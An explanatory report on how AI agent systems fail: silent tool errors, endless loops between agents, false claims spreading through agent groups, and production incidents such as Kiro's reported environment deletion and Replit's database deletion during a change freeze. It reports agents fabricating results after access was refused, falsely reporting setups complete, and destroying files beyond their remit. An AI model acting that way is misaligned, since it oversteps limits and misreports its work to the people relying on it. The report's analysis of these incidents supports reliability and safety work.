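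Results from other benchmarks are similar. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. In *When Tools Fail*, the recovery rate was 37% lower for silent errors than for explicit ones. AgentChaos, which Woo and colleagues cite, corrupts replies from the model service rather than from the tools, and this lowered first-try success by up to 50 percentage points.

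More capable models may not solve this quickly. *When Tools Fail* finds that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than general performance as models get larger. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which uses faults modeled on 57,240 discussion threads from open-source tool projects, concludes that making models larger does not make them fault tolerant. Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9 points less often, changed their next action 10 points more often, and recovered about equally well. Asking two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. Kraishan did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

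*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a working personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic checks reported no problems. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail. A logging function wrote the error message into the data stream for a model meant to find trends, and the model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The user received it as an ordinary daily report. Wu fixed the main fault by sending log messages to a separate channel. In another incident, the system saved a warning in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated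 question 36 minutes later, the model answered with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

Wu puts only four of the 22 incidents in this class, and in one of those a simple script, not a model, produced the misleading text. Most of the others were ordinary software failures, such as a job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In the longest, the operating system blocked a backup for 60 days. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

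A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, and the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. The tests' share is low partly because Wu chose silent failures, and a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent. The study covers one system, and its operators classified the failures themselves.

An agent can also invent a result after an explicit error. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. The agent had no data, but it still wrote a results file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another. When the agent got a note that retrying would not help and that it should inform the user, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

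Agents handle most clearly stated errors much better than this. When Li's services returned unambiguous errors, such as an outage or a renamed field, agents duplicated an action in 0.4% of episodes. In Kraishan's tests, a single timeout hardly changed how often a task ended in the right state. It therefore makes sense to turn silent errors into explicit ones before they reach the model. For example, the shop's software could replace a negative stock count with an error message, though it would still pass on a wrong count that looked reasonable.

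### Automatic cut-offs for failing tools

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a circuit breaker, which automatically blocks calls to a failing tool. In its examples, the breaker blocks calls when more than half of those in a minute return errors, or after five timeouts in a row, and tests the tool again after 30 seconds. AWS calls this the "single most effective control" against cascading failure but gives no measurements. AWS is more cautious about circuit breakers for ordinary clients, but the case for them is stronger with agents because they limit the load on the tool regardless of what the models do.

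A rule based on error rate should also require a minimum number of calls, because if an agent calls a tool once a minute, a single error is 100% of that minute's calls. If 100 agents share a tool and each stops after five timeouts, they may send 500 calls that time out before all of them stop, while a shared count could block the tool after five. Several agents using an outdated parameter name could also push the error rate past half and block a healthy tool for everyone else. Counting only timeouts and faults in the tool itself would avoid this.

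To an agent, a blocked tool is much like a missing one, and Kraishan's agents handled missing tools worse than any other fault. They reached the expected end state in 39.9% of trials when a tool was missing, 59.6% after a timeout and 63.3% with no fault. The timeouts happened only once, so the next call worked. Blocking a tool is therefore most harmful when the fault is brief and most useful when the tool would have kept failing.

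AWS also recommends falling back first to a second tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person. This is fairly safe for lookups but can again cause a double payment. Suppose the first payment service sent the $500 and its reply was lost. A second service has no record of the first one's idempotency key, so it would pay the supplier again. The agent should check whether the first payment went through before it switches, or hand the decision to a person.

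Cut-offs don't catch silent errors. A tool that promptly returns wrong stock counts has a recorded error rate of zero, so it stays in service. Kraishan's agents missed about four in ten errors of this kind.

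## Loops and errors that pass between agents

An agent that accepts a wrong value from a tool may pass it on to other agents, which then act on it without calling the tool. Agents can also get stuck in a loop in which each reply prompts another, even if none of the replies is false. Neither problem requires a tool to fail, so a circuit breaker would not stop them.

### Conversations that do not end

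*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented loop between agents. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. A user was prompting two of the agents every few messages, but they seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. After this false alarm, the researchers set out to create a real loop.

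Researchers created a loop by having a user tell two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Because every reply had to include a question, the instruction left no way for the conversation to end. It went on for at least nine days, until the owner stepped in. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

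The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which is very little for an agent. Three typical calls in Lu and colleagues' recordings would use more. The loop averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour, so an alarm for unusual spending would probably have missed it.

Other attempts by Shapira and colleagues had mixed results. When a user asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. The user then asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion and end the conversation.

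The researchers provoked these loops in a laboratory, but a similar one arose by itself in a working business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices, run by an agent called Claudius. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager and gave the two a channel for discussing strategy. Staff sometimes woke to find the agents had chatted all night and drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, each agent congratulates the other and announces a final conclusion. One message includes a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, but it also mentions an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", so it is poor evidence of how long the agents talked. Anthropic does not say what the chats cost. The company eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

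### Stopping rules that the model controls

Some loops can be detected in an agent's code before anyone runs it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that looks for places where a program could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 of them (0.7%). These are flaws in code rather than observed incidents.

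One of the flaws is in Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. Its code for web searches runs the usual agent loop, which normally ends when the model stops calling tools, but nothing in this part of the code guarantees that the loop will end. A limit of 50 calls would end it regardless of the model's output. Popular toolkits for building agents offer such limits, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers may leave them out, set them badly or attach them to code outside the loop.

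The scanner could not have found the loop between Ash and Flux, which came from an instruction in a chat. A limit on calls per task might not have stopped it either, because each new message could start a new task with a new count. A better rule would limit the number of messages two agents can exchange without a person taking part. This rule would also have prevented the owner's false alarm, since a person was taking part in that conversation. But it would interrupt agents doing long, useful work together.

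### Two agents that undo each other's work

Agents can also form a loop without exchanging any messages. Suppose the online shop needs 20 servers and keeps ten more in case an availability zone fails. An agent assigned to cut costs finds 30 servers doing the work of 20 and deletes ten. Another agent, assigned to keep the shop able to survive the loss of a zone, finds the reserve missing and launches ten servers. If each agent checks every half hour, and the two agents' checks are 15 minutes apart, they delete 480 servers a day and launch another 480, and the shop has no reserve half the time.

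This is an automation loop, in which automatic systems keep reacting to each other's actions without settling. Every tool call succeeds, and each agent can truthfully report that it has done its job. The cost-cutting agent can see how many servers there are and how busy they are, but not what the ten servers are for, so it can't tell a reserve from waste. If the other agent labels the ten servers as a reserve, and the software refuses to delete servers with that label, the number settles at 30. The oscillating cluster manager and AWS's flipping health checks lacked similar information, so both removed working servers.

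Knowing the purpose of an action does not help if the agents' goals conflict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents. One must keep products available, and the other must minimize the money tied up in unsold stock. The first agent orders enough for three months, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical, and the second starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products.

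These two agents react directly to each other's moves, so a label would not resolve the conflict. A person has to choose a common measure for them, such as profit, that shows how much stock is too much. As a backstop, software could pause both agents if they undid the same change three times in a day.

### Why false statements pass the checks

Software that rejects malformed messages checks each message against rules written in advance, such as a rule that an order must state a whole-number quantity. Whether the quantity is correct depends on facts outside the message. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a shipping agent books a fleet of trucks. All their messages are well formed, and the agents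 that receive the forecast never see the chart. A rule that rejected any forecast above three times last year's sales might catch the error, but it would also reject an accurate forecast of a surge in demand.

Plain language makes this harder, because a true statement can mislead too. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and reports that a substation is now "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that the substation is fixed, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A perfect fact-checker would have passed the first agent's report, because it was true. Separate fields for "about to fail" and "able to carry a full load" would have prevented the misunderstanding, but the designers would have had to foresee that the difference mattered. Agents write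 to each other in plain language partly because designers cannot foresee everything the agents will need to say.

### How a planted error spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false claim spreads through groups of agents working on staged tasks. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They then counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

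They tested six popular toolkits, which connect agents in three ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and the error advanced one agent at a time. In a star, a central hub agent exchanges messages with all the others, and the error reached them soon after the hub adopted it. In a mesh, agents broadcast to one another, and the error spread through the group within about three steps. With five of the six toolkits, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some groups with a reviewer.

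The researchers model the claim's spread like an epidemic. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it adopts it with probability β for each message it reads from an agent that does. If sⱼ is the probability that agent j holds the claim, an agent that doesn't hold it adopts it in the next round with probability 1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ), where the product is over all agents whose messages it reads.

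For the mesh, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If one agent in a group of five holds the claim and all five read each other's messages, these values give each of the other four a 37% chance of holding it after one round, 73% after two and 91% after three.

In the model, a rare error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius, which is larger when the network has more connections that feed back on each other. In the group of five, ρ is 4, so the error grows at first unless β is below about 0.6% (0.025 / 4), which means each agent would have to resist the claim more than 99 times in 100.

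This test is of little use for one-way chains. Their ρ is zero, so it predicts no growth, but the claim can still reach the last agent, which may write the final answer. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. Their model closely matches the measured spread, but they chose β and δ separately for each network shape, which makes a close match easier.

The experiment may also exaggerate the danger from ordinary mistakes. The false notice was in an agent's standing instructions, which models normally treat as authoritative, and a reviewer could not have known it was out of date without outside information. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setup. Wording that gave the claim false authority or urgency raised the rate to more than 75% with five of the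 six toolkits. Ordinary mistakes may therefore often fail to reach the final result, while a mistake that an agent presents as company policy is more likely to spread.

Correcting an error early should also limit the damage, but the evidence for this is weak. Xie and colleagues found that the number of "polluted rounds" rose from 1.0 when they intervened at the second step to 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. This measure counts the false material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

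### What a coordinator catches and what it costs

Designers often put a coordinator at the center of a group to catch the other agents' mistakes. In two star-shaped groups tested by Xie and colleagues, the coordinator stopped most errors that started with a worker, which had an infection rate of 9.7% in one group and 15.9% in the other. When the error started with the coordinator, the rate was 100% in both. If a group had one coordinator and nine workers, each equally likely to make the first mistake, then at rates of 100% and 9.7% the coordinator would account for more than half of the spread.

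In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. In one arrangement, called "independent", the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Extra turns |
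|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | None |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Coordinator and debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens the agents used, of the extra work caused by poor coordination. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents already failed at more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues say that groups failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The completion rates in the table give a ratio of about 1.2 for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other groups. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements. Independent agents never read each other's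 messages, so their score provides little evidence about errors that pass between agents.

Groups whose agents checked each other's work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. But every arrangement had the same total budget, so coordination used up effort that a single agent could spend on the task. Whether coordination helped overall depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator lowered the rate from 57% to 28%.

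Anthropic's shop provides some evidence from a deployed system. After Seymour Cash became the manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, as one would expect, since similar models share mistakes. A fixed procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer helped more, and made its quotes more realistic. Anthropic changed several things over the same period, so it could not measure the effect of each one separately.

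### Failing to repair mistakes

Agents that work together can recover from a mistake if one of them corrects it and the others accept the correction. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which groups of agents gave a wrong answer after more than one round of discussion. In 94.9% of them, agents failed to repair an error, for instance because they ignored a correction. In 83.4%, part of the problem was how the group made its decision, for instance by agreeing too early.

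The researchers compared the failures with 500 debates that ended in a correct answer. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. The table shows how common some errors were in each group, adjusted for the mix of tasks.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to repair an error | 37% | 94% |
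| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Part of the gap in repairs follows from how the debates were grouped, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer cannot have repaired every important error. The first two rows are more informative because they show that faulty reasoning and misuse of evidence were about equally common in both groups, so these errors cannot explain why some debates failed and others succeeded.

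Discussion still helped overall. The majority was right at the start of 39% of debates and at the end of 56%. Agents corrected about a third of the wrong majorities and overturned about 9% of the correct ones. The exception was a set of ethics questions, where discussion overturned a correct majority in 12% of debates and corrected a wrong one in only 3%. When only a minority of agents had the right answer at first, the group suppressed that answer more than twice as often as it adopted it.

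Giving agents better evidence reduced failures more than changing their number or organization. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Groups organized in a hierarchy switched between answers less often but failed just as often. The experiments were staged debates among open models, most of them small by current standards. Pitre and colleagues warn that agents working together through files and tools over a long period may fail in other ways.

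### Blocking false claims

Xie and colleagues also built software that checks messages before they reach other agents. It breaks each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to its sender, with the evidence, to be rewritten. The fastest mode passes on uncertain claims with a warning label. The balanced mode verifies uncertain claims from influential agents such as the hub, and the strict mode verifies all uncertain claims.

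The table compares these modes with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it. The figures are averages over three of the toolkits and several kinds of planted claims. A run counts as a success only if the final result is usable and free of the false claim.

| Method | Successful runs | Tokens per success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
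| Fast mode | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens per success as the fast mode but raised the success rate by only five percentage points. The fast mode did worse than its average with the toolkit LangGraph when the false claim was worded as if it had official approval, succeeding in only 58% of runs. Two existing protection systems kept the false claim out of more than three quarters of the final results, but only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable result.

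Detecting a false claim helped little unless the software also blocked it. When the researchers turned off blocking but left the checks on, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% without any protection. This fits Pitre and colleagues' finding that agents often continue with a wrong answer after being corrected.

The software verified uncertain claims using a small model and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. It would probably work less well where nobody has collected the relevant facts. The online shop's software could check a claim about how many boots were in stock against the database, but it would have no record to compare with an agent's explanation of why customers had stopped buying them.

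## Agents that changed production systems: Amazon's incidents and the catalogues

Companies rarely say publicly that an agent damaged a production system, meaning one that real customers use rather than a test copy. Amazon has discussed two cases involving its AI tools, both times to dispute a Financial Times report. In the first, an agent reportedly changed a production system itself, and in the second, an engineer followed an agent's bad advice.

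### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, reportedly stopped working for 13 hours in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, the AWS coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the software ran.

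*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's public reply to about February 20, 2026. In it, Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration and says no customers asked about it. According to a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the affected region was in mainland China, where AWS has two regions.

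Both accounts could be true, because one is about what the agent chose to do and the other is about why it was able to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a script or a person with the same permissions could have deleted it, but they would not necessarily have been as likely to. Settling this would require knowing how often engineers and agents with equal permissions delete something they shouldn't. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

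It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. By default, Kiro requests authorization before it acts, but users can change that setting. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step. The employee was describing both this incident and another involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, it had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so something probably happened that customers didn't notice.

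Neither side says the Cost Explorer failure spread. AWS keeps its regions largely separate, and most other services can presumably run without a tool that reports spending. The damage was probably limited by where the agent was working, since nothing in either account suggests that the agent limited its own actions. An agent with the same freedom in DynamoDB's environment could have done far more damage, because many AWS services depend on that database.

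### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, on March 5, shoppers could not check out or see account information or prices for six hours. Amazon attributed it to a faulty code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 6.3 million lost orders that day. It also cites reports of 120,000 lost orders on March 2, when checkout showed wrong delivery times.

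An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. That reply covers incidents from about a week, so even if it is accurate, AI-assisted changes may have contributed to earlier incidents in the several months that the deleted line covered.

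In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say in its reply which outage this was, so the lost orders can't be attributed to an agent's advice.

The error passed from an old page to the tool, then to the engineer, and then to the website. It resembles the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted in groups of agents, except that here a person took the last step. Companies often rely on a person in that position to catch the agent's mistakes. But engineers tend to ask for advice when they don't know the answer, so a wrong answer is hard for them to recognize.

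Amazon admits that its systems should have contained the engineering team's mistake better than they did. It also says that the week's incidents were unrelated to each other and did not involve AWS. The March 5 outage hit several functions of the site at once, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether this was a cascading failure, in which one failed part brought down the others, or whether all of them used the same faulty code.

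Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers must get two reviews and document each change before deploying it, according to NDTV. Automated reliability checks also apply. An Amazon executive called this "controlled friction".

The Financial Times had reported a different rule, under which senior engineers would approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues, and Fortune (2026) repeats the claim. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. Its denial is consistent with the reset, which depends on the system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped. The reset's rule seems better, because a bad change does the same damage whoever wrote it, and nobody has to decide how much help from an agent makes a change "AI-assisted".

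### Access rights and human review

Access rights limit how much damage an agent can do, and review makes harmful actions less likely to go ahead. Both seem to have been weak at AWS in December. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents it described, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

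Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. If they can, an agent that inherits their permissions gets every permission they might need in a year of work, even though its task may need very little. The online shop's manager can delete products, issue refunds and shut down servers, but an agent that marks boots as out of stock only has to read the stock database and change one field on each product page. If the shop gives the agent an account that can do only those two things, the worst it can do is mark every product wrongly, which the shop can reverse.

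Narrow permissions take work, because someone has to decide what each task requires. If that person forgets a permission the task needs, the agent has to stop, and after a few interruptions the manager may be tempted to grant it full access.

Review takes time too. If the shop's agents propose 300 changes a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, that is ten hours of work, and a tired reviewer will start approving changes without reading them. If the software asks for approval only for deletions, and there are six a day, the reviews take 12 minutes. But the software would then have to recognize every kind of destructive change, since overwriting a record with blanks destroys it as thoroughly as deleting it.

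TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester expects testers to turn to AI when they can no longer keep up. The studies of correlated errors suggest that an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

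A person who only watches an agent may be too slow to stop it. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files from a developer's machine in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files. To prevent such losses, the software has to wait for approval before it deletes anything.

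In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition. A backup that the agent had no permission to delete would protect against such a loss even if access rights and review both failed.

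These two failures destroyed valuable files, but neither took down a service that other systems depend on. No company appears to have publicly confirmed that an agent's action caused a major outage between September and early December 2026. In Forlini's account, some of November's outages came from patches for flaws that AI had found, not from an agent's actions.

### The Agent Incident Registry

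Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest of three recent catalogues of such cases, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record must have a working source and a quotation that supports it. One person assigned or approved the labels, and a second checked them all. The second person could see the first one's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

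In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning a real person or organization suffered a consequence. In most of the others, someone showed that harm was possible. The table divides the 336 records by how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack on a system in use | 56 | 44 |
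| A failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A flaw or threat disclosed responsibly, often by a researcher | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The 24% share of records with realized harm therefore mostly reflects how many researchers publish flaws. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Only 34 of the 81 harmful cases are accidents like the one reported at AWS. In one accident in the registry, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, reportedly during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any.

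In the registry, harm occurred in 8% of the 25 records where the agent needed approval for important actions and in 54% of the 59 where it was fully autonomous. This difference may not be due to human approval, because 23 of the 25 records in the first group are flaws and demonstrations that researchers or vendors disclosed, compared with 26 of the 59 in the second. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in the only case with approval and in 13 of the 16 fully autonomous cases, but one case is too few for a comparison. Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about autonomy from these figures.

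The wiki incident at Amazon would belong to a different group, in which a person acted on an AI system's output. The full registry has 36 such records, and 31 of them involved harm. A count limited to actions by agents would exclude all 36.

The registry also has a label for cascading failures, defined as faults that spread beyond their origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. A record can have several labels of this kind. Fixed rules assigned all the labels on 175 of the 451 records that have any. Kumar and colleagues intend the labels for finding cases and warn against using them to estimate how common each type of failure is. The label doesn't record how far a fault spread or what stopped it.

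### Cascades inside systems with several AI components

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines how failures pass between the parts of one system, such as a document retriever, a model that writes answers from the documents, and tools. It covers 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. Each incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or required an engineer to respond. Two researchers coded the incidents separately and reached close agreement after two rounds of discussion.

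| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout cascade | 10 | 6.7% |
| Endless retries or a deadlocked loop | 9 | 6.0% |
| Rate-limit cascade | 5 | 3.3% |

In a timeout cascade, one tool responds slowly and the coordinating software keeps each waiting task open, which takes up memory and blocks other requests. In eight of the ten cases, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. A cascade can also follow when components share a rate limit, which caps how many calls a client may make, and one of them uses it up. In one case of endless retries, a tool returned a malformed reply and the software kept calling it all weekend, at a cost of $2,400. The software had no exponential backoff, and nobody had marked that error as one it should not retry.

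These three types make up 16% of the incidents, but Paul and Nandy also report that in 34% of incidents, failures grew as they passed through later components. The larger figure includes content errors, such as when a retriever supplies irrelevant documents and the model uses them to write a fluent but wrong answer. Such errors can last a long time, since failures that health checks missed took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

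All of this spread happened inside one system. The researchers left out cloud provider and DNS outages unless the AI system had made the effects worse. They would not count an AWS outage that simply stopped ten companies' agents, so the study's figures cannot show how often agents fail because they share a provider.

The study also measured five remedies on a six-component test system, and two directly limited how far a failure spread. Circuit breakers cut the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory, connections and call allowance cut the share of affected requests from 78% to 28%. AWS's advice on circuit breakers includes no such measurements, though these come from one small system with faults the researchers chose. The study's breakers also have to monitor the quality of answers, because error counts miss silent failures.

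At least one of the incidents cannot have happened exactly as the paper describes. A program supposedly discarded 23% of its results because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed from Python to TypeScript. Both languages normally store these as the same number, so a test for equality would have passed. The real cause was probably something else. Because many of the reports are anonymous, outsiders can't check how common such errors are.

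### Failures sorted by missing control

The third catalogue, in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), sorts 62 agent failures by the kind of control that should have stopped them. Thirty-five came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and nearly all the rest came from companies' own reports and researchers' disclosures. Each case had to involve an agent that planned and used tools over several steps, and the source had to explain how the failure happened. The catalogue excludes robots and laboratory benchmarks but includes demonstrated attacks on production systems.

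A language model extracted the details from each source, fixed rules turned them into labels, and the first author settled disagreements. The main label was control of the individual agent in 52 of the 62 cases, interactions between agents in seven, human oversight in two, and operations (such as deployment and monitoring) in one. Interactions between agents were a contributing factor in ten more cases, so they played some part in 17 (27%).

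The main labels probably understate how often failures spread, because the labelling rule assigns each failure to the earliest control that would have stopped it. If one agent makes an error and ten others act on it, the case counts as a failure of the individual agent as long as better control of the first agent would have prevented it.

Telukunta and colleagues emphasize that 82% of the failures involved more than one kind of control, but a failure could meet that description without spreading from one system to another. For example, an agent with too many permissions and no reviewer would count even if it deleted a single file. The labels for contributing factors are also unreliable. When a model from another company coded the same cases, the two models agreed on average on only 17% of the labels that either chose.

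### Why the counts are not failure rates

None of the three catalogues counts how many tasks agents completed without harm. Suppose harmful incidents rise from 20 one year to 60 the next, while tasks rise from 10 million to 100 million. The rate falls from 2 incidents per million tasks to 0.6, but a catalogue would show only the increase in incidents. Companies that run agents could supply the number of tasks, though they would also have to report their failures consistently.

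Reporting currently depends heavily on who decides to talk. Researchers who find a flaw usually want to publish it, but the Cost Explorer interruption became widely known only about two months after it happened, when employees spoke to a newspaper. The AI Incident Database added it in April 2026. Without those employees, the interruption might never have entered any catalogue, since it had prompted no customer inquiries.

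The counts also depend on definitions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, while the registry has 34 harmful cases of this kind for generative agents. Cyera and the employer of the registry's authors both sell security products for AI, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The catalogues' counts can't be added together because they share some sources.

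The AI Incident Database's well-documented entry *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both accounts of what caused the Cost Explorer case, but an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. Anyone who counted cases by that field would unknowingly accept the newspaper's account of a disputed cause.

The catalogues contain little evidence on whether access rights or human review limit damage. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed, and the level of tool access is unknown for all 487. In the Cost Explorer case, the public does not know what the engineers asked Kiro to do, whether anyone approved the deletion, or why recovery took 13 hours. Amazon may be able to answer the first two questions from its own records, since an agent's software handles every instruction and tool call and can log them.

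## How large a failure among agents could become

Records of past incidents cannot show how bad a future one might be. The failures that public reports attribute to an agent's own actions, such as deleted files or an interrupted billing tool, were small compared with the outages at AWS and Microsoft. Some researchers expect much worse failures once agents are common and depend on each other, while others expect ordinary reliability problems that operators will learn to contain. The closest precedent is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many independent firms reacted to one another.

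### Why some researchers expect severe failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network becomes faster when agents replace people in it. The network can also grow larger, because software is easy to copy, and it becomes denser, because a general-purpose agent can connect to many kinds of systems. An error can then spread to more places, and people have less time to catch it.

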